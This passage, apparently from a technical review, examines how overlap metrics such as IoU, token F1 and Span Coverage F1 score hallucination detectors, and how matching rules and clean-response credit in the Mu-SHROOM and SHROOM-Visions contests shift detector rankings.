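GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped at least part of 7,542 (74.9%) of the 10,066 spans that the human annotators had marked, but the boundaries often differed a great deal. When GPT-5-mini flagged too much, its span was on average 23 words longer than the annotated one, and when it flagged too little, its span was on average 31 words shorter.

Differences of that size can greatly lower an overlap score. If an annotator marks 5 words and the detector flags those 5 plus 23 more, the IoU is 5/28, or 0.18. In one translation example, the token F1 was 0.077 and the sentence F1 was 1. The published precision and recall fit an annotation of 2 tokens and a prediction of 24, with one token in common, which would make the IoU 0.04. The averages may exaggerate the typical difference, though. Annotators marked 10.5 words per response on average, so a shortfall of 31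 words must come from unusually long annotations.

That left 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these as labelling errors, where the annotated text was supported by the source, was a reasonable paraphrase, or was a fragment or duplicate. It classified 14% as overgeneralisations, 11% as unsupported details, 7% as facts attributed to the wrong source or person, and 3% as subjective language. If all the labelling errors are real, removing them would raise the share of spans that GPT-5-mini at least partly flagged from 75% to about 89%.

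That higher figure is best treated as an upper estimate. No human checked the categories, and *SHAM-Bench* describes them as approximate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same company, so they may apply similar standards for what counts as supported. The audit looked for labelling errors only among the annotated spans that GPT-5-mini missed. The spans it overlapped may also be mislabelled, in which case some of its apparent successes are errors that match the annotation's.

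The audit makes it much more plausible that low overlap scores reflect disagreement about span boundaries. A detector can have a token F1 near 0.5 and still touch three quarters of the annotated spans, so a low score alone is weak evidence that it missed the errors. The same caution applies to a low IoU between two detectors, where a researcher could check what share of each detector's spans touch the other's. If the share is high in both directions, the detectors probably disagree mostly about boundaries, and if it is low, they are flagging different content.

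However, a detector can touch every annotated span by flagging the whole response, as detector C does in the Curie sentence. The share of annotated spans touched therefore needs a baseline from shuffled spans, just as IoU does. A high sentence score can't replace this share, because detectors A and D also get one without touching any annotated span.

### Do the rankings survive differences in annotation style?

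The datasets in *SHAM-Bench* follow different guidelines, some favouring the shortest possible spans and others broader ones. The researchers acknowledge this but believe it doesn't affect the overall ranking of detectors. They don't test this belief, and their results give some reason to doubt it.

| Detector | FaithBench summaries | Older summaries (Zhou) | RAGTruth summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
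| GPT-5-mini | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.541 |
| RAGTruth model | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.835 |
| *LettuceDetect* | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.695 |
| FAVA | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.761 |
| PsiloQA model | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.053 |

These are token F1 scores for a single task, and a different detector scores highest on each dataset. Annotation style is only one possible cause, since the datasets also differ in which models wrote the summaries and how much of the text is hallucinated. Averaging over many datasets could cancel out differences in style if they favoured different detectors equally often, but RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the examples, and two of the detectors learned its annotators' habits in training. On the three tasks without RAGTruth examples, GPT-5-mini has an average token F1 of 0.454 and the RAGTruth model 0.373, although the RAGTruth model scores higher overall.

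The researchers' view seems reasonable for a detector that wins by a wide margin on most datasets, but none of the seven detectors does. The two leaders differ by only 0.02 when scored in tokens, which is too small a gap for the average to rank them reliably. Settling the question would require two sets of human annotations on the same responses, one marking minimal spans and one marking broad spans, and a ranking of the same detectors against each set.

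## Experiments that score the same spans under different matching rules

Belikova and Rykov came close to such a test, but with human annotators instead of detectors. They illustrate the problem with a single prediction, whose score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 when they compare it with annotations in characters, words, entities and sentences. They use the usual metric for each annotation, so the example can't separate the effect of the unit from that of the scoring rule. Their main experiment uses characters throughout and varies only the scoring rule and the reference.

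### Annotators scored as if they were detectors

The experiment uses the 154 answers in the English Mu-SHROOM test set. Belikova and Rykov treat each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's output and build two references from the other annotators' marks on the same answer. The majority reference keeps the characters that more than half of the others marked. The union reference keeps every character that at least one of them marked, so it is usually much broader.

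They calculate six measures:

- Exact span F1 counts a flagged span as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where a reference span does.
- Character F1 compares the two masks and ignores how they divide into spans.
- Character IoU does the same with the IoU formula.
- DetEval-1D adapts a measure for programs that find text in photographs. A flag matches a reference span if it covers at least 80% of that span and at least 40% of the flag lies inside it. Several flags can jointly match one reference span, or one flag several reference spans, but each span involved then earns 0.8 instead of 1.
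- CLEval-1D adapts a similar measure from *CLEval* (2020). It counts correctly flagged characters and subtracts one character for each extra piece when several spans on one side match a single span on the other.
- Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose themselves, counts a flag as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference span.

Suppose most of the other annotators marked "Vienna" in the Marie Curie sentence, one marked "born in Vienna", and the annotator being scored marked "in Vienna". The majority span is then "Vienna" and the union is "born in Vienna". The table shows the scores for this example next to the averages from the experiment.

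| Measure | Example, majority | Example, union | Experiment, majority | Experiment, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval-1D | 1 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

DetEval-1D and Span Coverage F1 move in opposite directions when the reference changes from the majority to the union. The span "in Vienna" extends beyond the majority reference, "Vienna", but fits inside the union, "born in Vienna", so it passes Span Coverage F1's containment test only against the union. It passes DetEval-1D's 80% test only against the majority, because it covers all of "Vienna" but only 64% of "born in Vienna". Exact span F1 falls in the experiment because the pooled marks of about ten people rarely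 have the same boundaries as one person's marks.

Macro-averaged IoU falls from 0.561 against the majority to 0.462 against the union, but when Belikova and Rykov pool all the answers, IoU hardly changes (0.455 against the majority and 0.461 against the union). The other two measures still move in opposite directions after pooling, with Span Coverage F1 rising from 0.369 to 0.713 and DetEval-1D falling from 0.534 to 0.198.

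Part of the rise in Span Coverage F1 is automatic, because every character in the majority is also in the union. Any flag that fits inside a majority span therefore also fits inside a union span. A reference that covered the whole answer would contain every possible flag. Belikova and Rykov don't report a baseline from shuffled spans, so it's unclear how far 0.750 is above chance.

### How common is nesting?

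The argument for a containment rule depends on how often people choose wider or narrower boundaries around the same error. Belikova and Rykov examined 6,280 pairs and found that 1,403 (22.3%) were nested, meaning one person's marks lay inside the other's. They excluded pairs with identical marks and pairs in which either person marked nothing. With 1,665 sets of marks on 154 answers, there must be at least 8,180 pairs in all, so at most about 17% of them are nested.

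On the other hand, the count misses some nesting, because it includes a pair only if both people marked the same number of spans. If one person marks "Vienna" and "1876" separately and another marks "Vienna in 1876", the first person's marks lie inside the second's, but the pair is left out.

IoU poorly distinguishes nested marks from partly overlapping ones. In 376 cases, an annotator's marks lay strictly inside the union of the others' marks and had the same number of spans. Their average IoU with the union was 0.503, slightly lower than the 0.551 average for marks that only partly overlapped the union. Span Coverage F1 separates the two groups, with 1.000 for the first (by construction) and 0.347 for the second.

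### Span Coverage F1 and its weakness

Let P be the set of flagged spans and G the set of reference spans. The measure combines two shares:

P_cov = (number of flagged spans that lie inside some reference span) / |P|

R_cov = (number of reference spans that contain some flagged span) / |G|

Span Coverage F1 = 2 × P_cov × R_cov / (P_cov + R_cov)

Suppose an answer reads "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1876." and the reference spans are "born in Vienna" and "in 1876". A detector flags "Marie", "Vienna" and "1876". Two of its three flags lie inside a reference span, so P_cov is 0.67. Both reference spans contain a flag, so R_cov is 1 and Span Coverage F1 is 0.80. The IoU is only 0.38 because the flags and reference spans together cover 26 characters but overlap on just 10.

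This would be useful for comparing a probe with a judge. If the probe flagged only the last token of a wrong date and the judge flagged the whole date, the probe would get full credit, but the IoU would be low.

Span Coverage F1 gives the same credit however small the flag is. Belikova and Rykov tested this by flagging one character inside each reference span. The score was 1.000, although the flags covered only 3.1% of the reference text on average and the IoU was 0.031. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with character F1 or IoU. A user who saw one highlighted letter in a false paragraph would know roughly where to look, but not how much of the paragraph to distrust.

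Belikova and Rykov didn't use the six measures to rank actual detectors. Studies that match whole spans provide the evidence on whether the choice of rule changes which detector comes first.

### Pass marks for whole spans

*ToolHACE* tests detectors on answers that a language model wrote from the output of software tools, such as a weather service. It pairs flagged spans with reference spans and accepts a pair if the IoU exceeds 0.75. It counts unmatched flagged spans as false alarms and unmatched reference spans as misses.

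With a threshold like this, a one-character difference can change a detector's score from 1 to 0. If the reference is a 45-character clause, a detector that flags 34 of those characters has an IoU of 0.76 and scores 1. A detector that flags 33 has an IoU of 0.73 and scores 0, the same as if it had flagged a different sentence. The near miss also counts as both a false alarm and a miss, so a detector that flags all three errors but falls just below the threshold on one has an F1 of 0.67.

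Small boundary differences lower IoU most for short errors, because one extra word is large relative to their length. If the reference is "2023" and the detector flags "in 2023", the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57, and the match fails. But a detector could miss 20 characters of a 90-character sentence and still pass.

This may explain part of the pattern in *ToolHACE*'s results. Wrong values, such as a wrong year, are usually short, while the reference span for an offer to use a non-existent tool is often a whole sentence. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, had a span F1 of 51.0 out of 100 on wrong values and 77.5 on the offers. The larger *LettuceDetect* model, trained on RAGTruth, scored 10.7 and 66.8. A model of the same type trained on *ToolHACE* itself scored 59.3 and 70.9, so in-domain training helped far more with the short spans. That training may have taught the model where annotators place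 boundaries, or to recognise wrong values at all. Re-scoring the same flagged spans at a lower overlap threshold would distinguish the two.

Another limitation of *ToolHACE*'s span scores is that they cover only the hallucinated answers whose error type the detector identified correctly. GPT-4o and the larger model trained on *ToolHACE* have similar average span scores (65.8 and 64.7), but they scored 65.0 and 93.6 on whole answers. GPT-4o's span score therefore probably covers fewer answers, and perhaps easier ones, so the similar span scores don't show that the two models locate errors equally well.

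### Two rules that reverse a ranking

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, trained detectors for errors in answers about images and scored them under two rules. The first is a partial match. For each reference span, it takes the flag that covers the largest share of the span's tokens and uses that share as the score. It does the same for each flag, then combines the two averages into an F1. The second rule pairs each flag with at most one reference span, choosing the pairs so that as many as possible have an IoU of at least 0.5. If M is the number of accepted pairs, the score is

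F1 = 2M / (|P| + |G|)

On 500 answers from M-HalDetect, one of four sources in the test set, the two rules disagree about which detector is better:

| Detector | Partial match | One-to-one match at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 48.4 | 41.6 |
| HalluScope-8B | 47.2 | 45.3 |

In one M-HalDetect example, Jin and colleagues observed that Gemini-3-Pro flagged neighbouring words as well, while their own model's flags were tighter. If Gemini does this often, that would explain the reversal, since a flag that is too long still earns some credit under the partial match but can fall short of the pass mark.

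The reversal is not strong evidence about which detector is better. Jin and colleagues trained their model with a reward based on the IoU of matched spans, which is close to what the second test measures. The lead under the partial match is also small, and a version of their model trained without the reward for naming error types scored 48.5, just above Gemini. The example does show that a researcher could make either detector win by choosing the matching rule.

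Both of their rules allow two spans to match only if they overlap in position. Earlier versions compared only the words in the spans, so in the Curie sentence, "in Vienna" and "in 1867" would have received some credit for sharing the word "in", although they contain different occurrences of it. The position constraint removes that error, but the formula as written still allows a related one. The spans "in Vienna" and "Vienna in" overlap in position and contain the same two words, so their token IoU is 1, although their character IoU is 0.5. Comparing positions instead of words would avoid this.

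### Where should the pass mark be?

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for cultural and linguistic errors, offers a way to choose the IoU threshold for matching spans. A language model was given pairs of spans with their explanations and asked whether the two spans concerned the same problem. The researchers then found the word-level IoU threshold that best reproduced these judgments for each detector. The median across the tested detectors was 0.2, well below the usual 0.5 or 0.75.

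At an IoU threshold of 0.2, detector A's flag on "Vienna" matches detector B's flag on "born in Vienna" (word IoU 0.33) but not detector C's flag on the whole sentence (0.13). Both results seem right. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B would count as having found different errors.

The threshold of 0.2 may not suit hallucination detectors. Cultural errors can be vaguer than a wrong date, and the language model whose decisions served as the standard was also one of the models tested. The threshold also reproduced those decisions imperfectly, with an average F1 of 0.79. *JuICE* found that stricter thresholds lowered most detectors' scores by similar amounts and largely preserved their order. Rankings therefore seem less sensitive to the threshold than scores are, except when two detectors have close scores and one flags longer spans, as on M-HalDetect.

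### When one flag covers two errors

Rules that require a minimum overlap between spans treat split and merged spans very differently from masks, which ignore span boundaries. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which presents a question-answering system for research papers, gives the example of a 100-character passage containing two relevant 45-character spans with a 10-character gap between them. A system that returns the whole passage as one span scores 0 under exact matching, although its word-level precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1. *ACL-Verbatim* uses this example to argue for ignoring span boundaries.

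That is reasonable for a system that quotes relevant passages, but a hallucination detector may need to show how many errors there are. Suppose the two spans are separate errors. One detector flags all 100 characters as a single span, and another flags the errors separately but misses 4 characters of one and 5 of the other. For the partial match, the table treats each character as a token.

| Measure | One flag over both errors | Two flags, slightly short |
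|---|---|---|
| Character IoU | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Partial match | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| One-to-one match at IoU 0.5 or 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 |

Character IoU gives the two detectors the same score, even though a person correcting the answer might fix the first error under the long flag and overlook the second. One-to-one matching gives them different scores but exaggerates the difference, since the long flag scores 0 despite covering both errors.

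Splits cause the reverse problem. A token classifier that misses the word "in" might flag "born" and "Vienna" where the reference is "born in Vienna". The mask IoU is 10/14, or 0.71, but neither piece has an IoU above 0.43 with the reference, so matching at a threshold of 0.5 gives a score of 0. Span Coverage F1 gives 1 because both pieces lie inside the reference, so it ignores splits, though it penalises merges heavily.

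Researchers who study text in photographs have dealt with the same problem for years. *PopEval* (2019) points out that one-to-one matching at an IoU of 0.5 makes no allowance for splits or merges, and criticises the original DetEval for giving them all the same weight. A different pairing procedure wouldn't help, because a flag with an IoU above 0.5 must have more than half its length inside the reference span, so it can't also have an IoU above 0.5 with a second, separate span.

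### Credit for longer flags

A rule that accepts any overlap as a match avoids rejecting near misses, but makes it easier to score well with long flags. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) recommend partial credit for this reason in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. If a flag and its matched reference span share k characters, the pair adds k divided by the flag's length to precision and k divided by the reference span's length to recall.

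*Beyond Prompts* (2026) compared any-overlap matching with partial credit on 600 English–Russian translations in which experts had marked the errors. It scored language models and another expert against those marks. Switching from any-overlap to partial credit lowered the other expert's precision by 5.7 points and that of three model-based systems by 14.3 to 19.5 points. The models' recall fell by only about 2 points, so the flags that overlapped the experts' marks mostly covered them but extended well beyond them.

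Under a third rule, GPT-5.4 decided which flags described the same error, regardless of their boundaries. The additional expert then had an F1 of 53.1 and the same three systems scored between 51.7 and 54.1, so the systems matched the experts about as well as another expert did. One of the three systems also used GPT-5.4, so this rule could have favoured that system. *Beyond Prompts* concludes that both the ranking of the systems and how they compare with humans depend on the matching rule.

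Developers can also exploit this difference, even unintentionally. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a contest entry for finding errors in Arabic translations, included a step that widened flagged spans. The step raised its score by 0.0090 under the contest's rule, which is partly based on character overlap, but by only 0.0019 under partial credit, so most of the apparent improvement came from the choice of metric.

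### Comparing two detectors without a reference

If neither detector is the reference, a score should stay the same when the two change places, or the researcher should report it both ways. The measures differ on this:

| Measure | What it estimates | Same after a swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Character IoU | How much of the flagged text both detectors flagged | Yes |
| Exact span F1 | How many spans have identical boundaries | Yes |
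| One-to-one match with a pass mark | How many spans are close enough to count as the same | Yes |
| DetEval-1D | How many of one detector's spans the other almost fully covers | No |
| Span Coverage F1 | How many of one detector's spans fit inside the other's | No |

When "Vienna" is compared with "born in Vienna", Span Coverage F1 is 1 if the longer span is the reference and 0 if the shorter one is. DetEval-1D gives the opposite results. Under either measure, the arbitrary choice of reference span would make one detector look perfect and the other useless.

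Some researchers accept a match when either span contains all or most of the other. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the overlap by the length of the shorter span and accepts a pair at 0.8. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which extracts supporting evidence from text, accepts a pair if either span contains the other or if their Jaccard index is at least 0.6. A flag on a whole response would pass either test with every span that another detector flagged. *STaR-DRO* would count all of those spans as found, but the translation-error paper allows each span only one match, so the long flag could match only one of them.

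Character IoU is the best starting point for comparing two detectors because it is symmetric and accounts for length. One-to-one matching with a low pass mark adds an estimate of how many flagged errors they have in common, and containment in each direction shows whether one detector consistently flags more text around the same places. The results for the four detectors in the Curie example are below, with a pass mark of 0.2 measured in words.

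| Pair | Character IoU | One-to-one match | First inside second | Second inside first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Vienna) and B (born in Vienna) | 0.43 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C (whole sentence) | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D (1867) and C | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Containment alone can't distinguish A and B, which found the same error, from D and C, where C flagged everything. The IoU and the match can. However, B matches both A and C even though A and C don't match each other, so researchers can't safely group flags from several detectors by linking every matching pair.

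The two containment scores also shouldn't be averaged, because different kinds of disagreement can produce the same mean. A and B agree on the error but disagree about its boundaries, and their scores of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5. Two detectors that each flag two spans, one identical to the other detector's and one unrelated, score 0.5 in both directions and have the same mean.

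## Contests that rank detectors by overlap with human annotation

Two large contests have ranked hallucination detectors by character IoU with human annotations. Mu-SHROOM received 2,618 submissions from 43 teams in 2025, and SHROOM-Visions received 623 from 27 teams in 2026. The contests share several organisers and use the same formula, but they build the reference differently, and SHROOM-Visions has many more responses without any marked error. Both differences affect which detectors score well.

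### The two scores in Mu-SHROOM

Vázquez and colleagues calculated IoU against the majority reference. They also reported Spearman's rank correlation between a system's probabilities and the annotators' marks, which is 1 if both put the characters in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Teams could submit a mask, probabilities or both. If a team sent only probabilities, the organisers flagged every character above 0.5. If it sent only a mask, they gave flagged characters a probability of 1 and the rest 0. They averaged each score over all answers in a language and ranked the teams by IoU, using the correlation only to break ties.

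The organisers also scored two trivial entries, one that flags nothing and one that flags every character:

| Language | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Best team | Best team's lead over flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.020 | 0.537 | 0.642 | 0.105 |
| Finnish | 0 | 0.486 | 0.648 | 0.163 |
| Chinese | 0.020 | 0.477 | 0.554 | 0.077 |
| French | 0 | 0.454 | 0.647 | 0.193 |
| Basque | 0.010 | 0.367 | 0.613 | 0.246 |
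| Arabic | 0.047 | 0.361 | 0.670 | 0.309 |
| English | 0.032 | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.302 |
| German | 0.027 | 0.345 | 0.624 | 0.279 |
| Italian | 0 | 0.283 | 0.787 | 0.505 |
| Hindi | 0 | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.476 |
| Czech | 0.130 | 0.263 | 0.543 | 0.280 |
| Catalan | 0.080 | 0.242 | 0.721 | 0.479 |
| Farsi | 0 | 0.203 | 0.711 | 0.508 |
| Spanish | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.531 | 0.346 |

A detector that flags a whole answer scores the share of that answer that most annotators marked. One that flags nothing scores 1 on answers whose reference is also empty and 0 on all others, so its average score is the share of answers with an empty reference. In English, 5 of the 154 test answers had an empty reference.

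Flagging everything beats flagging nothing in all 14 languages because the organisers chose answers that seemed to contain a hallucination. On mostly accurate text, flagging nothing would score higher. For example, if 80% of responses had no hallucinations and half the text in the others were wrong, flagging nothing would score 0.80 and flagging everything would score 0.10.

In Chinese, only 6 of the 26 teams beat the baseline that flags all of the text, and Huang and colleagues, who placed first in five other languages, were not among them. One team's entries in six languages match this baseline on both scores to four decimal places, so that team probably flagged everything. Its Chinese entry placed seventh. Spanish has the lowest winning score of any language, but the winner's lead over the baseline is the fifth largest. The low Spanish scores therefore partly reflect how little text the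 annotators marked.

### When IoU and the rank correlation disagree

HausaNLP's English entry had a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of only 0.0325, while three teams with lower correlations, between 0.34 and 0.39, had IoUs of about 0.45. Vázquez and colleagues describe HausaNLP's predictions as correlated but far from accurate. The entry almost certainly flagged nothing, perhaps because all its probabilities fell below the cut-off. In their appendix, its IoU is identical to that of a baseline that flags nothing, and it beat that baseline in 0.00% of 100,000 random redraws of the test answers. If the two had merely tied on average, each would have won some of the draws.

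The Spanish winner, ATLANTIS, had the opposite problem, with an IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.01. Its file probably paired a good mask with one constant probability. To four decimal places, its correlation equals that of the two trivial baselines, which give every character the same probability. A mask this good would normally correlate with the annotators' marks even if its ones and zeros were used as the probabilities. The team's English and German entries also match the baselines' correlation, while its French entry had an IoU of 0.52 and a correlation of 0.41. Vázquez and colleagues instead take such a gap as a sign that a model makes good yes-or-no decisions but ranks characters poorly.

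A detector can score 1 on either IoU or correlation and 0 on the other. Suppose every annotator marks "Vienna" in the Marie Curie sentence. One detector gives those six characters a probability of 0.4 and the rest 0.1. Its correlation is 1, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it flags nothing, so its IoU is 0. A lower cut-off, such as 0.3, would raise its IoU to 1. Another detector submits the correct mask but gives every character in the sentence a probability of 0.9, so its IoU is 1 and its correlation is 0. Its probabilities don't help a reader decide which flags to check first.

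IoU and correlation also rank entries differently in less extreme cases. Among the ranked Spanish entries, Huang and colleagues had the highest correlation (0.60) but came sixth by IoU. Prompt-based submissions had about the same IoU as the others but slightly lower correlations, possibly because a prompted model returns marked text more naturally than graded probabilities.

### How reliable is the Mu-SHROOM ranking?

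The random redraws also show how often each team would keep its place on a different sample of answers. The winner beat the runner-up in 65% of draws in Arabic and only 54% in Hindi. Catalan and English were the only two of the 14 languages where the winner did so in more than 95% of draws. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that most differences between neighbouring places have little statistical support. Larger gaps, such as the 0.30 between the best English team and the flag-everything baseline, are more reliable.

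Patterns across many submissions may be more informative than individual rankings. About 53% of submissions used retrieval, looking up documents to check the answer against. A randomly chosen submission with retrieval had a 70% chance of a higher IoU than one without. The p-value is below 10⁻⁵⁹, but this overstates the certainty because many of the 2,618 submissions were variants from the same 43 teams. The teams also described their own methods, and those that used retrieval may have been stronger in other ways.

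On individual answers, annotator agreement has a low to moderate correlation with system IoU. Its correlation with the rank-correlation score is weaker, ranging from 0.04 in Swedish to 0.27 in Spanish. In Chinese, agreement has a correlation of 0.37 with IoU but only 0.04 with the rank-correlation score. One likely reason is that IoU relies on a majority vote, which turns a narrow split among annotators into a firm yes or no, while the rank correlation uses the split itself.

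### SHROOM-Visions counts every annotator's marks

*SKstars at SHROOM* explains that three annotators review each answer in SHROOM-Visions, so a marked character has a probability of 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how many of them marked it. The contest's reference includes every character with a probability above 0, so one annotator's mark is enough.

Vázquez and colleagues apply the same cut-off to the systems, so a detector that gives a character a probability of 0.01 counts as flagging it. Such a value would not have counted in Mu-SHROOM, but in SHROOM-Visions a detector that gives small probabilities to correct text could flag the whole response. The public task page, Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions*, describes the IoU without stating a cut-off, although participants also received the scoring program.

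Suppose two annotators mark "Vienna" in the Curie sentence and a third marks "born in Vienna". The two references then give these scores:

| Detector | IoU with the majority reference | IoU with the any-annotator reference |
|---|---|---|
| A (Vienna) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| B (born in Vienna) | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| C (the whole sentence) | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The cautious detector loses more than half its score, while both of the more liberal detectors gain.

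A short calculation shows how much more liberal a detector should be. Let J be its pooled IoU so far, with overlap I and union U. It now considers flagging another k characters, each of which is in the reference with probability q. On average this adds qk to the overlap. It adds only (1 − q)k to the union, because the union already includes all of the reference. The IoU therefore rises if

q / (1 − q) > J, or q > J / (1 + J)

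At an IoU of 0.5, a detector should flag any text with more than a one-in-three chance of being in the reference. If each of three annotators independently marks a phrase with probability s, the chance that at least one marks it is 1 − (1 − s)³, which passes one third when s is about 0.13. The chance that at least two mark it is 3s² − 2s³, which passes one third only when s is about 0.39. Under the SHROOM-Visions rule, a detector should therefore flag a phrase that only one annotator in seven would mark. Real annotators tend to notice the same errors, which brings the two thresholds closer together.

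The best IoUs were 0.49 in English and Italian, 0.51 in French and 0.53 in Chinese. The contest's headline figure of 0.51 is the average of these four scores, but no team's own average was that high. TÜRKSAT, which led in English and Italian, averaged 0.50 over the four languages, and Ehsan and colleagues, who led in French and Chinese, averaged 0.49. These figures don't show that detection got worse after Mu-SHROOM, because the texts, the references and the share of clean responses all changed.

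### Does one empty side earn full marks?

When neither the detector nor the annotators flag anything, the IoU is 0/0, and both contests count it as 1. When only the detector flags something, Mu-SHROOM gives 0. The rule for SHROOM-Visions is less clear. Vázquez and colleagues write that items with empty predictions or references get 1. Taken literally, this means only one of the two has to be empty, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score.

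The contest's baseline that flags nothing scored 0.155 in English, 0.168 in French, 0.163 in Italian and 0.255 in Chinese. These scores match the share of responses in each language that no annotator marked, so an empty prediction scores zero unless the reference is also empty.

When the reference is empty, SHROOM-Visions in practice follows the Mu-SHROOM rule and gives 1 only if the detector also flags nothing. Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, ran the official scorer on their detector after pairing each answer with the wrong image. The detector then flagged text in almost every French answer, and its IoU on the French development set fell from 0.450 to 0.224. Flagging nothing would have earned 0.297, and no detector could score below that if an empty reference alone earned 1.

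### How a detector gains by flagging nothing

Suppose a detector assigns a 75% probability to a response containing an error, but it locates boundaries poorly and averages an IoU of 0.30 on responses with errors. If it flags its best guess, its expected score is 0.75 × 0.30, or 0.225. If it flags nothing, its expected score is 0.25, because a clean response with no flags scores 1. Flagging nothing is therefore the better choice under this rule, even though the response probably contains an error.

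In general, let c be the probability that the response is clean and j the IoU the detector can expect if it is not. Flagging nothing is better when c > (1 − c)j, or

c > j / (1 + j)

The worse a detector is at locating errors, the less likely a response has to be clean for flagging nothing to give the better expected score. At j = 0.30, a probability of 0.23 is enough.

The table applies this to 100 responses, 25 of which have no errors. Whenever one of these detectors flags text in a response with errors, its IoU is 0.30.

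| Detector | Mean IoU, 25 clean responses | Mean IoU, 75 responses with errors | Overall IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags something in every response | 0 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Flags nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Flags nothing in 20 clean responses and 20 with errors | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.365 |

The third detector has the best overall score, although it misses every error in 20 responses where the first detector found something. It deserves some of this advantage, because users benefit when a detector leaves error-free responses alone. But leaving an error-free response unflagged earns as much as marking an error perfectly, which hardly any detector does.

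Some teams built in a rule for when to flag nothing. The detector of Kulakov and colleagues removes all flags from an answer if either its score for the whole answer or the average of its five highest character probabilities is too low. Across the contest, systems flagged nothing in 35% of responses on average, while annotators marked nothing in only 19%. On average, at least 16% of all responses must therefore have had text marked by annotators but none flagged by the system.

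### SpanCalib-VLM: 0.91 on clean responses, 0.39 overall

The system in *SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) combines a token classifier's probabilities with spans proposed by a fine-tuned judge. Across 379 English validation responses, its IoU was 0.391 overall, 0.913 on clean responses and 0.196 on responses with marked errors.

The figure of 0.913 is the share of clean responses in which the system flagged nothing. It doesn't measure overlap, because the IoU on a clean response can only be 0 or 1. The three scores imply that 103 of the 379 responses were clean and that the system flagged nothing in 94 of them. Those 94 responses contribute 0.248 to the overall score, or about 63% of it.

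The results at different cut-offs show how little the overall score depends on finding errors:

| Cut-off | Clean responses | Responses with errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.854 | 0.217 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.913 | 0.196 | 0.391 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.065 | 0.317 |

At a cut-off of 0.50, the system found almost none of the marked text but still scored 0.317. A text-only version of the token classifier scored slightly lower (0.312), even though its IoU on responses with errors was nearly twice as high (0.115).

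On the English test set, the system's overall IoU fell to 0.255. Abebe and Moslem attribute the drop to the difficulty of generalising to new data, but the test set also had a smaller share of clean responses, 15.5% compared with 27% in the validation set. Even if the system had performed as well on each kind of response as it did in validation, its overall score would have fallen to 0.307. The smaller share of clean responses can therefore account for about three fifths of the drop.

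The mix also affects comparisons between languages. The system's highest test score is in Chinese (0.343), and Abebe and Moslem attribute its strong Chinese validation results to the way tokens align with Chinese characters. But a detector that flags nothing scores 0.255 in Chinese. The system's lead over that baseline is 0.087, smaller than in English (0.100), French (0.132) or Italian (0.147).

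Vázquez and colleagues list one contest paper about the metrics themselves, Harish's (2026) *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. The title's claim is true of some systems but not all. The credit can't exceed the share of clean responses, so it makes up at most 32% of TÜRKSAT's English score, 48% of the best Chinese entry's score, and 61% of SpanCalib-VLM's English score.

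This credit can also hide real progress. Kulakov and colleagues showed the model each answer twice, so that it had already processed the whole answer when it scored each position. On 157 held-out English answers, the second copy raised the IoU on answers with errors from 0.235 to 0.294, but raised the overall IoU by only 0.009. The two figures imply that the improved detector wrongly flagged text in about six more clean answers, which cancelled most of the gain.

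### The same systems on different kinds of response

The SHROOM-Visions test set combines SHEEP's human-written answers with randomly chosen and pre-selected model answers. In Chinese, a detector that flags nothing scores 0.048 on the human-written answers and 0.480 on the randomly chosen ones, because annotators marked nothing in nearly half of the randomly chosen answers.

| Chinese entry | Human-written answers | Random model answers |
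|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | 0.575 (1st) | 0.515 (12th) |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 0.574 (2nd) | 0.566 (3rd) |
| SpanCalib-VLM | 0.156 (17th) | 0.540 (7th) |
| Flag nothing | 0.048 | 0.480 |

SpanCalib-VLM finds little of the marked text in the human-written answers but beats TÜRKSAT on the random ones. Two teams scored below the baseline that flags nothing on the random answers. A user whose model usually answers correctly might prefer the ranking on random answers, since false alarms would often be a nuisance. Someone who needs to find errors in a faulty text would learn more from the results on the human-written answers.

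The rank correlation has the same problem. It is undefined when a detector gives every character the same probability, and Vázquez and colleagues then assign a score of 1 if the detector and the annotators both find no hallucination. The flag-nothing baseline therefore gets 0.155 in English on this measure too. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that future contests add a separate score for empty responses. Reporting IoU separately for clean and marked responses, as Abebe and Moslem do, would already show most of the information lost in the average.

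### Are the published rank intervals too wide?

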